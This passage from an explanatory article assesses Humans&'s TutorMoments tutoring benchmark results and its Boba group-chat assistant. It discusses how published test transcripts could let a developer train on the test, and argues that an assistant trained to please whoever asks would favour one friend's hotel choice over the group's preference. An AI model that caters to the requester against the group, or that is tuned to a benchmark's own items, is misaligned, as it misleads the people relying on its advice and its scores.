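The cause of the rise is less clear. Every model Ai2 tested did better when its instructions explained the trade-off between helping and holding back, so the scores show the effect of training only if GLM-5.3 and Ampersand Tutor had the same instructions. Ai2 also published the transcripts and the teachers' annotations, so a developer could train a model on the same moments used in the test. The rise would mean much less if Humans& had done that.

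Averaging the scores can also hide a weakness. A tutor that scored 0.95 for scaffolding, 0.95 for avoiding too much help and only 0.36 for rigour would average about 0.75, although it missed most of its chances to challenge a student. The scoring program also detects rigour less reliably than scaffolding. Even a tutor with a good score for rigour could be relying on a few strategies. Ai2 found that models often just asked students to explain their answers, while human tutors used more varied strategies and were much more likely to let students work independently.

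The biggest limitation is that no child takes part. The simulated student can see the whole original lesson, including what happened after the model took over, and Zhang and colleagues found in pilot runs that such students learned unnaturally well. A real nine-year-old might guess, get bored or say "yes" to avoid the question. The paper also cites 2025 research by Bastani and others, which found that AI without careful teaching design could improve students' practice but make them worse at later work without AI. TutorMoments measures only the tutor's behaviour, which doesn't guarantee that a student learns.

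Still, the result is decent evidence that Humans& can train a model to hold back when that is better for the person, which is nearly the opposite of training it to finish a task without them. Of everything the company has released, this work best fits Peng's remark about complementary machines. It also fits Ross's earlier research on tutoring, so it may have come more from that research than from any founder's reasons for leaving a lab. But each student works alone with the tutor, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can help people work with each other.

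### Does Boba help people work together?

That was the more distinctive promise, and it depends on Boba, which Humans& released on 22 October 2026. By then, AI assistants in group chats were not new. OpenAI had begun testing group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, two months before Humans& announced itself. According to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025), the pilot ran in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and OpenAI suggested using it to organise trips and events. Three days before Boba's release, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, opened a group assistant called Wabi to the public. It can make a calendar or tracker inside the chat and help plan a trip, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

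If Boba differs from these, the reason is probably how Humans& trained its model. OpenAI ran its group chats on GPT‑5.1 Auto, which picks one of the company's existing models for each reply. The founders' argument implies that using existing models isn't enough, because a model trained to please one person may serve a group badly.

Suppose one of four friends asks an assistant to choose between a hotel and a campsite. She would rate the hotel 9 out of 10 and the campsite 6. The other three have less money, and would each rate the hotel 3 and the campsite 7. An assistant trained to please whoever asks would recommend the hotel. One trained on everyone's ratings would recommend the campsite, because it averages 6.75 across the group and the hotel only 4.5. But it would first have to find out what the other three want, and they may not like to admit that they are short of money.

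Even the better recommendation might not help the friends work together. If the assistant asks each of them privately and then announces the campsite, it has made a good decision for them, but the first friend may never learn why the others preferred it. It could instead tell the group that cost seems to matter to several people and let them discuss it. That takes longer and could be awkward, but the friends would understand each other better next time. Some of them would probably prefer the quick answer, so a company that trained on immediate ratings would again have the problem Zelikman described.

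An assistant that works in groups can do either of these things, so Boba's format alone doesn't settle the question. Its one-to-one mode is even closer to existing chatbots. Humans& doesn't appear to have published evidence about how people use Boba, which had been out for only about six weeks by early December.

When ChatGPT's pilot began, Axios reported that most users so far preferred to use AI one-to-one. If Boba's users have the same preference, Boba would in practice be another personal assistant, whatever the founders intended. That would partly vindicate the labs they left, which have mostly built products for one person at a time.

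Counting group chats wouldn't be enough to show the opposite, since people can spend a lot of time in a chat without getting anything done. A better study would randomly assign groups to Boba or an ordinary messaging app, then check a month later whether members had kept to their plans and still thought them fair. It would also need to count how often members talked to each other directly. Anthropic's survey of its own engineers raised concerns that people would collaborate less as they did more with Claude, and an assistant inside a group chat could have the same effect if members began to address most of their messages to it.
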